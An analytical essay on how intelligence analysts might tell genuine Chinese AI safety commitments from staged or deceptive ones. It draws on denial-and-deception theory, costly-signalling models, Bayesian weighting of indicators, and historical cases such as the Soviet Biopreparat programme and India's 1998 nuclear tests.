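# Denial and deception risks in reading China's AI safety posture

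## What are denial and deception, and what would they mean for AI safety?

In intelligence work, denial means hiding the truth from a rival, and deception means getting the rival to believe something false. Analysts developed these concepts by studying camouflaged missiles, secret factories and broken arms treaties. The concepts also matter for judging how seriously Chinese leaders and laboratories take the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control. People outside China have to judge this largely from what Chinese organisations choose to show them.

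In July 2026, Zhou Bowen presented a framework for evaluating advanced AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institution that also trains its own large models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as a single process that combines tests of capability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use, and keeps running them throughout a model's life. An analyst in Washington might have to tell a senior official what this framework shows about China.

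Some of the facts are encouraging. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform that scores models on hundreds of benchmarks, and Paul Triolo left the conference thinking that its researchers treat safety as part of engineering. But he also found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to an Alibaba or DeepSeek model before release, or that its findings automatically influence a regulator's approval. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, reports that China's frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. They can both be right, since Triolo was writing about an institution that tests models and Graylin about the companies that release them. To an analyst, the presentation would look much the same whether the framework governs release decisions or exists mainly to impress visitors.

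### Definitions

Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define denial as trying to block information that would let an opponent learn the truth, and deception as trying to make an opponent believe something untrue. The two usually go together, because a false story is believable only while the facts stay hidden. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, a history by a former CIA analyst, adds that a deceiver can place "true but tailored" information in open sources. A safety framework could therefore mislead even if every sentence in it were accurate, for instance if a laboratory described in detail the one model it had tested thoroughly and left out its other five.

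Purpose is part of the definition too. Van Vleet's *Tactical Military Deception* (1985), a thesis by a US Army major, summarises earlier work by the deception scholars Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who held that every deception aims first to shape the target's beliefs, then through them the target's actions, and finally to benefit from those actions. In the Shanghai case, American officials might come to believe that Chinese laboratories test their models carefully and therefore relax controls on chip exports, which would give Chinese developers better hardware. An analyst who can show only that Washington has a false impression has not yet shown deception.

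Daniel and Herbig also separated deceptions that mislead from those that only confuse. Van Vleet illustrates the difference with a duel between two forces, Blue and Red, in which the first killing shot wins. Blue sets out a dummy. If the dummy looks more real than Blue does, Red fires at it and loses. If the two look equally real, Red has a fifty per cent chance of picking the right target, and holding fire to get a closer look gives Blue time to shoot first. A deception can therefore help the deceiver even if the target doesn't fully believe it. By inference from this military case, a government that cannot decide whether its rival is slowing down AI development may lose time by waiting to find out.

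For the rest, the vocabulary is simple. Denial means keeping an observer from seeing something true, for example by secrecy or by closing sources. Deception means leading an observer to believe something false, for the deceiver's benefit. A country's safety posture is what its government, laboratories and institutes say and do about AI risk, taken together. Seriousness is a narrower thing, the willingness to give up speed, capability or money to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Nobody can observe seriousness directly, so analysts rely on indicators: observable facts that serve as evidence about something hidden. (Some indicators carry more weight than others, because an insincere sender would find them too expensive to produce.)

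Staging, finally, means producing visible safety activity that does not affect what a developer builds or releases. If a company's testers report a dangerous capability, and the company publishes a report on its testing methods but releases the model unchanged on the planned date, the testing was staged in this sense. Staging need not be intended to mislead foreign observers, since a safety office can write reports in good faith that no engineer reads. It becomes deception when someone uses the reports to make an observer believe that they influence the developer's decisions.

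### Six ways to hide or to show

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods under each. The second column below follows the one-line definitions that EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, gives from his 1982 article *Towards a General Theory of Deception*. The examples are hypothetical, and none describes a known act by a Chinese organisation. No published study seems to apply Whaley's scheme to AI safety.

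| Method | How it works | Hypothetical AI safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the real by making it invisible | Testers find that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and the company leaves both the finding and the test out of its public reports. |
| Repackaging | Hides the real by disguising it | A laboratory trains a model to attack computer networks and lists the project as defensive security research. |
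| Dazzling | Hides the real by confusing the observer | An institute issues dozens of overlapping benchmarks and scores, so that outsiders cannot work out which ones, if any, decide a release. |
| Mimicking | Shows the false by having one thing imitate another | A company copies the risk thresholds and review board of a foreign safety policy, and its managers never consult either. |
| Inventing | Shows the false by displaying another reality | A ministry announces a national centre for testing models before release, but the centre has no staff and no access to models. |
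| Decoying | Shows the false by diverting attention | Officials steer foreign visitors towards a cautious civilian laboratory while a faster programme runs elsewhere. |

Masking is close to pure denial, but repackaging and dazzling are partly deception, because the observer ends up with a wrong or muddled belief in place of the missing fact. In Bruce's example of repackaging, the Soviet Union built deep underground wartime command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised them to look like research and development facilities in American satellite images. Analysts at a US Air Force studies group worked out their real purpose in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies across ten years of imagery. The Soviet Union could not edit those images, whereas someone reading a laboratory's safety framework usually has only the text that the laboratory chose to publish.

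Mimicking is probably the hardest of the six to detect in a document. A company that sincerely wanted a good safety policy would also borrow from the best foreign examples, so resemblance to a Western policy is weak evidence of deception. Godson and Wirtz describe how successful deceivers have fitted false information to what the target already finds plausible. Western readers will readily accept a text written in the vocabulary of Western AI safety, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

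### Who produces the indicators

Different bodies publish on AI safety in China, with party and state bodies at the top. In 2026, Xi Jinping gave his first keynote at the Shanghai conference and spoke of keeping AI safe and controllable. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led on AI rules, and companies must file their models with it before they can legally launch them in China. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, places this regulator directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department, which helps explain what the regulator looks for in a model.

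Much of the technical detail comes from standards bodies. Graylin and colleagues name TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which emerged around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is a network of organisations, and foreigners looking for a Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute have found it an awkward match. Triolo sees a division of labour behind it, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the testing systems, while Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, work on which risks to test for and on international standards.

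Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu make pledges, publish test results and decide what goes into a product. They are not always clearly separate from the state. Graylin, for example, describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned. The institutes are not wholly separate from the industry either, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models, operates commercially and may also judge its competitors' models.

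This spread of authors bears on how likely a nationwide deception is. Godson and Wirtz argue that a campaign needs an overall plan, a good understanding of the target, channels that reach it, some feedback on whether the story is working, and coherent action by many ministries and agencies. A national effort to fake an AI safety posture would have to keep regulators, professors and rival companies to the same story for years, while a single company would need only a communications office to make its own record look better. Nationwide deception still deserves attention because, as Godson and Wirtz also hold, authoritarian governments regularly use denial and deception as an instrument of rule.

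They also point out that diplomats, academics and business travellers carry a deceiver's message convincingly, because these people seem to have come across it by accident. Much of what Graylin and colleagues report comes from conversations at and around the conference, often with people whose organisations want something from Washington. This is a reason to ask, for each claim, whether the speaker would have said the same thing to a Chinese colleague, but not a reason to discard the conversations.

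### One word for safety and security

A reader in Washington can also misread China's AI safety posture when no one is trying to deceive them. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and in Chinese discussion of AI the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability. English-speaking specialists tend to take "AI safety" to mean work on catastrophic misuse and loss of human control, which is better called frontier safety. Chinese regulation has so far dealt mainly with content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits.

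In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw it as a sign that leading developers in both countries agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project thought this agreement was largely imagined. It pointed to a standard that the internet regulator released in March 2025, which ten of the signatories had helped draft. The standard calls for "red-teaming", which Western researchers commonly use to mean trying to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. In the standard, it involves a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that developers must update every month, and violations of "core socialist values" come first in the list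 of risks.

So a company might truthfully state that it red-teams its models every month for *anquan* risks, which a translator renders as "safety risks". An analyst in Washington then assumes the company tests for pathogen and cyberattack risks, when the questions may have been about Taiwan. In that case, the analyst would believe something false even though nobody had lied.

The overlap between signatories and drafters supports the China Media Project's argument that these companies knew the political meaning of *anquan* when they signed, but they could also have meant safety in the technical sense. The word's meaning may also be changing. Triolo thought the 2026 conference showed that Chinese discussion was beginning to include loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, while Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and information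 control. For now, analysts have to work out what *anquan* means in each document, preferably from the Chinese text.

### Four things that look alike

Suppose a Chinese company announces, "We test every model for safety before release," and it later emerges that nobody outside the company has seen a test for biological misuse. The announcement could have at least four explanations.

It could be deception, in which case the company's leaders know they run no such test, want foreign governments to think otherwise, and expect to gain from it. To establish this, the analyst needs evidence about what the leaders knew and intended, which open sources seldom contain.

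Secrecy could also explain why a company publishes no test results. The company may have run the test and kept the results to itself, perhaps because they would help a competitor or somebody trying to build a weapon. The effect on the analyst is the same as that of deliberate denial, though the company may not have been thinking about Washington at all. Secrecy can also hide good news, because a laboratory that quietly cancelled a dangerous model would look the same from outside as one that never checked whether its model was dangerous.

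The company might instead be exaggerating. It tests some models for some risks, but says "every model" in its publicity because investors and local officials like to hear it. The claim is false, but it is based on real testing and probably wasn't aimed at foreign analysts. An analyst can often find out how much of it is true by asking which models and risks the tests covered.

Mistranslation is the fourth possibility and the easiest to check. If the Chinese original uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", and the test files concern political content, then the announcement was true when the company made it.

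An analyst would do well to start with the easy checks: read the original, ask about scope, and find out whether the company also keeps its results from domestic readers. If the false impression remains after these checks, it is more reasonable to suspect deception, though the checks don't prove it.

### What depends on the answer in Washington

Export controls are the most immediate example. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American limits on advanced chips harm safety because a lab short of computing power will cut corners on testing. In Shanghai, the request he heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Easing the controls might lead to real safety work if the developers mean what they say about testing, but if the testing is for show, the United States would get only paperwork in return for helping Chinese firms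 build more capable AI.

The difficulty with agreements is verification. Godson and Wirtz warn that complicated treaties tempt violators to hide and mislead, and that the other parties are slow to abandon a treaty on suspicion alone. The effect on the pace of development may matter most. An American government that thinks Chinese laboratories would match a slowdown has a reason to consider one, while a government that thinks every Chinese safety measure is for show will see little point. The United States could lose its lead if it trusts China wrongly, but if its suspicion is misplaced, both countries could keep racing when each would have accepted a slower pace.

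American intelligence has made the second mistake before. James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, acted on what Bruce calls an exaggerated image of all-pervasive Soviet deception. Suspicion over one Soviet defector, Yuri Nosenko, divided the agency for a decade. The experience left many CIA officers hostile to the subject of deception, and they were still resisting it in the early 1980s, when the Air Force analysts were learning what the Soviet Union had really built near Chekhov.

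## What makes one indicator more informative than another?

An analyst can misjudge China by believing too much or, like Angleton, by believing too little. Avoiding both mistakes requires knowing which evidence deserves weight. A minister's speech, a published safety framework and a cancelled product are all indicators, but a government or company that cared nothing about safety could produce some of them far more easily than others. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem since about 1970, mostly in relation to wars and job applications.

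### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people manage the impressions they make, and applied it to governments. According to Jack Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis separated signals, which a government can send with little effort, from indices, which would take too many resources to fake or are too much a part of what the actor is. A minister's promise to put safety before speed is a signal, since a minister with no such intention could say the same words. A data centre's electricity use is closer to an index, because a developer cannot train a large model without electricity.

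Actors can manipulate indices too, a problem Jervis also studied. The Soviet Union did so when it disguised its command posts near Chekhov. An index can also be genuine but irrelevant to the question. For example, electricity use shows roughly how much computing a developer does, but not whether anyone tests the resulting model for dangerous abilities.

Snyder treats Jervis's two terms as forerunners of what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, though the match isn't exact. The economist Michael Spence borrowed both words from Jervis but kept "index" for traits a person can't choose, such as age, and used "signal" for anything a person can choose, including something as expensive as a degree. Spence's usage suits AI safety better because most available indicators are things somebody decided to do. How far to believe them depends on how much someone had to give up to do them, and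 on who had to give it up.

### Why the difference in cost matters

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. An able applicant is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. The employer can see only how much education each has. A given amount of education, y, costs a less able applicant y but an able one only y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. In the example, education doesn't make anyone better at the job.

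Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, T, and 1 to everyone else, so being taken for an able applicant is worth 1. An able applicant will get the education if 2 − T/2 > 1, and a less able applicant will go without it if 1 > 2 − T. Both conditions hold when 1 < T < 2, and the employer's rule is then right because only able applicants reach the threshold.

If T is 1.5, the education costs an able applicant 0.75 and a less able one 1.5, so only the able applicant finds it worth buying. If T is 0.8, the costs are 0.4 and 0.8, and everyone buys it. If T is 2.5, the costs are 1.25 and 2.5, and nobody does. In general, a signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones when

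cost to a sincere sender < value of being believed < cost to an insincere sender.

This separation condition concerns the difference between what a serious government and an unserious one would lose by taking the same action, so a large expense alone doesn't show that a government is serious. If a testing centre would cost each of them $50 million, and each would gain more than that from being believed, both will build it. A much smaller sacrifice might separate them. A developer that lets outsiders read its internal test records loses a few days' work if the records are honest, and perhaps its reputation if they are not.

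The value of being believed can change as well. If Washington offered to relax its chip controls in exchange for evidence of safety work, Chinese developers would have more to gain from looking serious about safety. In Spence's example with T at 1.5, raising the value of being believed from 1 to 2 makes the education worth getting for less able applicants too, so it no longer distinguishes them from more able ones. This suggests that an indicator that was reliable when nobody rewarded it may become unreliable once a policy depends on it.

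Spence's model fits AI safety imperfectly. The employer in it eventually finds out how good each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a laboratory was serious. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation, but Alibaba or a Chinese ministry will deal with foreigners for decades, which gives it some reason to be honest even when a single lie would benefit it. The model does apply well to unintentional signals. Spence's applicants need not think of themselves as signalling, and a company that delays an AI model for its own reasons can likewise inform foreign observers without meaning to.

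### Four ways of paying

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible to other states. They can tie their hands with a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of signal, and the paper names the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

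Suppose the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that country. The construction is a sunk cost, and the yearly upkeep is an installment cost. Quek illustrates reducible costs with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Jervis had pointed out that President Kennedy's naval blockade could have been a bluff. But Kennedy also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which had an immediate cost but would have made a war less costly. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. That report was among the last intelligence to reach the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before he wrote to propose a settlement.

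In 2023 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does next | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
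| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later by following through | More interpretable models, commitments to help develop AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. This is looser than Spence's condition, because an insincere sender could still find the signal worth sending despite that loss. The judgements that follow are inferences from applying Spence's condition to CSET's examples, not CSET's own findings.

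### Would the examples separate anyone?

A public promise to test models can be evidence of sincerity because only a company that breaks it faces a penalty, but this depends on someone noticing the breach. In a hypothetical case, a company gains 10 from making the promise and would lose 30 if the public caught it cheating. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected penalty is only 3, and an insincere company will promise as readily as a sincere one. If the chance is one in two, the expected penalty is 15, and the insincere company does better not to make the promise. A promise to "test responsibly" is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than a promise to let a named outside body run a named test before each release, because a breach of the specific promise is easier to detect.

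The penalty for breaking a public pledge can be small even when everyone notices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes AI companies moving away from commitments they made in public, and a pledge that a company can drop so openly does not constrain it much. Quek cites research suggesting that audience costs, the domestic punishment leaders face for breaking public commitments, also matter in authoritarian states such as China. He also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. Votes in multilateral bodies are probably the least informative indicators, since a government can vote for a safety resolution without changing anything in its laboratories.

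Registration rules take more effort, but they may show seriousness about a different problem. China's filing rule mostly serves content safety, so a government with no interest in loss of control would still have had a good reason to adopt it. Spence made the same point about jobs: a qualification can be informative for one kind of work and useless for another, because the people who acquire it easily may be good only at the first. A testing facility has a related weakness, because engineers can use the same equipment to find a model's dangerous behaviour and to improve its performance. A developer that wasn't serious about safety could therefore recoup much of its spending. A facility that could only test whether models help with pathogens would be better evidence, even if it were smaller.

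Sustained verification comes closest to meeting the condition, because each inspection merely inconveniences a developer with nothing to hide but could expose one with a secret programme. However, the tools are not ready. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, they would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a facility that both sides had checked, where they could run computations without exposing private data. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles.

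Until such tools exist, a government can only promise to accept them, and Quek warns that a sender may later stop meeting its instalments. An analyst would therefore do better to count completed inspections than announced ones. Accounting for chips could support a developer's claim to have slowed down, but it would reveal little about how carefully the developer tests its models.

CSET's reducible costs look weaker. In Quek's version, the sender recovers its money only by following through. But a developer indifferent to catastrophe could also recover the cost of interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, because the research can help engineers fix faults and reassure business customers. Helping to develop an investment standard requires little more than staff time. Adopting an alternative design principle might show which developers value safety if the safer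 design were noticeably worse at something customers pay for, because other developers would not accept the lost sales.

Companies have also sent costly signals by withholding products. *Decoding Intentions* counts Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue that it could not recover. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, though he has an obvious interest in this account. A company also gives up little by delaying if its model isn't finished or it lacks the computing power to serve customers, so an observer needs to know that it had a competitive product ready to sell.

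A later case supplies more of that information. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could attack computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and tests, and gave selected technology partners access. The system card makes it harder to argue that the model wasn't ready. However, Anthropic wrote the card itself, and the partners' access may have offset some of what it lost by withholding the model.

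Observers don't always weigh costs as Spence's model suggests. In December 2017, Quek ran four online experiments, one for each mechanism, with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry it out. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a high cost made the threat much more believable, but a low cost made it no more believable than no cost. Reducible costs were the only type that made the threat more believable even when low.

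In the sunk-cost and installment versions, X paid the same amount whether or not it carried out its threat, yet a high price was still persuasive. An expensive testing centre might likewise impress officials before anyone asks whether a government that wasn't serious about AI safety would have built it too. Observers can also make the opposite error and ignore an informative signal. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

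### Putting numbers on an indicator

Analysts can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how well an indicator separates serious developers from others. The analyst estimates how probable an observation would be if a developer were serious, then divides that by how probable it would be if the developer were not. The result is the likelihood ratio. The analyst multiplies the prior odds that the developer is serious by this ratio to get the updated odds. All numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

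An analyst who assigns a 0.4 probability that a Chinese developer is serious about safety has odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. The developer then publishes a safety framework. A serious developer would do so with probability 0.95 and an unserious one with probability 0.8, since frameworks take little effort to write and investors like them. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to about 0.79 and the probability of seriousness from 0.4 to about 0.44.

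Suppose the developer had instead delayed a release by three months after a safety test, and outsiders could check that the model was ready. A serious developer would do this with probability 0.3 and an unserious one with probability 0.03. The ratio is 10, so the probability that the developer is serious rises from 0.4 to about 0.87.

In a hypothetical group of a hundred such developers, forty are serious. Thirty-eight of the serious developers and forty-eight of the others publish a framework, so an analyst who selects every developer with a framework ends up with mostly unserious ones. Twelve of the serious developers delay a release, compared with an average of about two of the others.

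On the same figures, if the developer publishes no framework, the probability that it is serious falls from 0.4 to about 0.14, because nearly every serious developer would have published one. If it never delays a release, the probability falls only to about 0.32, since most serious developers would not have delayed either. With these numbers, the absence of a common, easily produced indicator is stronger evidence against seriousness than its presence is for it.

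These results depend heavily on the 0.03 probability that an unserious developer would delay a release. If the true figure were one in ten, perhaps because a delay makes good publicity, the ratio would drop from 10 to 3 and the final probability from 0.87 to 0.67. Analysts usually have little data on how unserious developers behave, so it makes sense to check whether the conclusion holds across several values.

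Analysts who agree on how informative an indicator is can still disagree about China if they start from different probabilities. An analyst who began at 0.1 would reach only about 0.53 after seeing the delay, while one who began at 0.7 would reach about 0.96.

### When someone fakes the indicator

So far, the unserious developer has produced indicators only for ordinary reasons, such as publicity or local regulation. Staging adds another route. Let p(serious) and p(unserious) stand for the probabilities of seeing the indicator from each kind of developer when nobody stages anything. If an unserious developer wouldn't otherwise have produced the indicator, it now fakes it with probability s. The ratio becomes

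p(serious) / (p(unserious) + s(1 − p(unserious))).

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a developer removed a dangerous ability before release, and that the probability of such a report is 0.6 if the developer is serious and 0.05 if it isn't. With no faking, the ratio is 12, and an analyst who started with a 0.4 probability that the developer is serious ends at about 0.89. If s is 0.1, perhaps because a few developers can choose a friendly evaluator, the ratio falls to about 4.1. If s is 0.3, the bottom of the fraction becomes 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.335, the ratio falls to about 1.8, and the analyst ends at about 0.54. The indicator has then lost most of its value, even though seven in ten of the unserious developers who could fake it don't.

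If s rises above about 0.58, unserious developers would produce the report more often than serious ones, so the ratio falls below 1 and the report becomes slight evidence against seriousness. This is an extreme case, but it resembles the suspicion people feel towards a reference letter with no reservations.

The value of s depends on the separation condition. If faking an indicator costs an unserious developer more than it would gain from being believed, s should be close to zero, and s should rise as that gain rises. However, an indicator's expense does not guarantee a low s. In models where an act only sinks costs or only ties hands, leaders don't bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army does both, because the state pays for it whether or not there is a war and it improves the chance of winning one. Bluffing is possible in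 his model. A testing centre that also helps engineers build better models may be similar, because the developer gains a useful asset even if nobody believes its claims about safety.

An analyst should set s high only for a reason specific to the indicator, such as an easy way to fake it or a sender who chooses the only witness. If the mere possibility of faking justified a high s for every indicator, no evidence could count in China's favour, and the analyst would be repeating Angleton's position.

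### Five indicators, one order

The likelihood ratios of independent indicators multiply. If five Chinese companies each publish a safety framework, and each framework has the ratio of 1.19 from the earlier example, the five ratios multiply to about 2.4. That would raise the probability that the industry is serious from 0.4 to about 0.61, so the weak indicators together seem to provide fairly good evidence.

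Now suppose that a ministry had told all five companies to publish by the end of the year. After the first framework appeared, the other four were certain to follow, whether or not anyone was serious, so each of those four has a ratio of 1. All five together have a ratio of about 1.19, and the probability is back at 0.44, because the analyst has observed only one event, the ministry's order. If the companies had some freedom in how to respond, the combined ratio would be between 1.19 and 2.4, and differences between their frameworks would be more informative than the fact that they all had one.

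CSET argues that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make commitments on AI more credible. That makes sense when a company could have contradicted its government and chose not to. But if a ministry drafted the company's statement, or the company expected trouble for disagreeing, the statement adds little to the government's own.

Shared sources can create the same problem without any order from above. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that has long called for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Axios reports that the grades rested largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others, did not answer. The 37 indicators help show where a company is weak, but if one communications office wrote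 the documents behind twenty of them, misleading documents could skew all twenty.

To judge whether a new indicator adds information, an analyst can ask how surprising it would have been if the developer were unserious, given the indicators already in hand. After five frameworks published under the same ministry order, a sixth would not be surprising. If an outside laboratory downloaded the developer's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and test, and found that it refused to help with a pathogen, that would be new information, because an order to publish could not have produced the refusal.

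## How have states faked or hidden compliance before?

To judge how informative an indicator is, an analyst has to estimate how an insincere government would behave. Past disputes over weapons and hacking provide some real examples, but the record omits any violations that were hidden successfully and includes accusations that nobody has been able to confirm.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

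The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. According to Medical Xpress (2016), it secretly kept and expanded its programme for decades. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the early 1970s that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat also did real civilian work, which made the cover hard to disprove. Growing bacteria for vaccines takes much of the same equipment as growing them for weapons, so photographs of the buildings could not show what they were used for.

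The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. The spores came from Compound 19, a military laboratory separate from Biopreparat. According to an account from UTMB, a Texas medical school, a maintenance worker removed an air filter and nobody replaced it before production resumed. The military told neither the public nor the civilian authorities, according to the newspaper Dawn, and local health officials had to work out for themselves what was killing people.

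Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The story was persuasive because parts of it were true. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) confirms that sheep and cattle south of the city died of anthrax in the same month, and that the region's livestock had carried the disease since before 1917. Officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned it at highway checkpoints. Because the military had withheld information from civilians, some of the doctors who repeated the explanation may well have believed it.

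American agencies attributed the deaths to an accident at the laboratory, but they had no access to the city. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and reported 79 intestinal cases with 64 deaths, and 17 skin infections with none. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking Moscow to admit independent scientists, attended their presentations with three of his later co-authors. The four found the physicians' account plausible but thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and the pattern of infection.

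Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with relatives, notes from 42 autopsies and a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies in 1979 had by then published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

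The researchers worked out where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and placed 57 of them in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Some of the patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes at a base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but rarely during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and the earliest animal case with a documented diagnosis dated from 5 April. So the sheep that Soviet officials had blamed were probably killed by the same cloud of spores.

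Meselson and colleagues could show where the anthrax came from, but not what the laboratory had been doing with it. Insiders revealed more about that work. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large weapons programme behind the civilian front. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up the buildings and controlled the itinerary, but Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for. They saw equipment that did not fit the civilian explanation and left believing him.

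Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped manage those visits. He said he joined the return visit to American sites in December 1991 expecting to find a secret programme like his own, and was surprised to find none. He moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account of what Biopreparat had done. In May of that year a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. The chairman of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee then questioned that claim.

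The Soviet Union blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. That story had lasted thirteen years by 1992, and the *Science* study that refuted it came out two years later. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, kept its civilian cover for about fifteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

### India's nuclear tests of 1998

India's 1998 nuclear tests did not break an agreement, because India had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But India had to hide its preparations from the United States, which had noticed similar preparations less than three years earlier and pressed it to stop.

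Burr (2013) recounts from declassified documents that American intelligence detected signs of preparations at India's nuclear test site in late 1995. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed satellite imagery to a senior Indian official to try to head off a test. India didn't test that winter, but the pictures showed Indian officials roughly how much detail the satellites could capture and which activity on the ground had revealed the preparations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a May 1998 *New York Times* report headlined "U.S. May Have Helped India Hide Its Nuclear Activity".

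Indian accounts published after the tests describe how the army used that knowledge. Engineers at the Pokhran site, in the Rajasthan desert, did much of the work at night and scheduled it around satellite passes. By morning they had put heavy equipment back where it had stood the day before, so that successive images would look alike. Scientists visited in army uniform. Only a small group knew the plan, so diplomats could reassure foreign governments without lying. According to the EurAsian Times, American officials complained afterwards that India had fooled them into thinking it would not test.

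Yet India's new leaders had been open about their general intentions. Nuclear Weapon Archive quotes Atal Bihari Vajpayee declaring on 18 March 1998, the day before he became prime minister, that his government would "exercise all options including nuclear options". On 11 May, less than eight weeks later, India set off three devices, and Vajpayee announced the tests the same day. India set off two more on 13 May.

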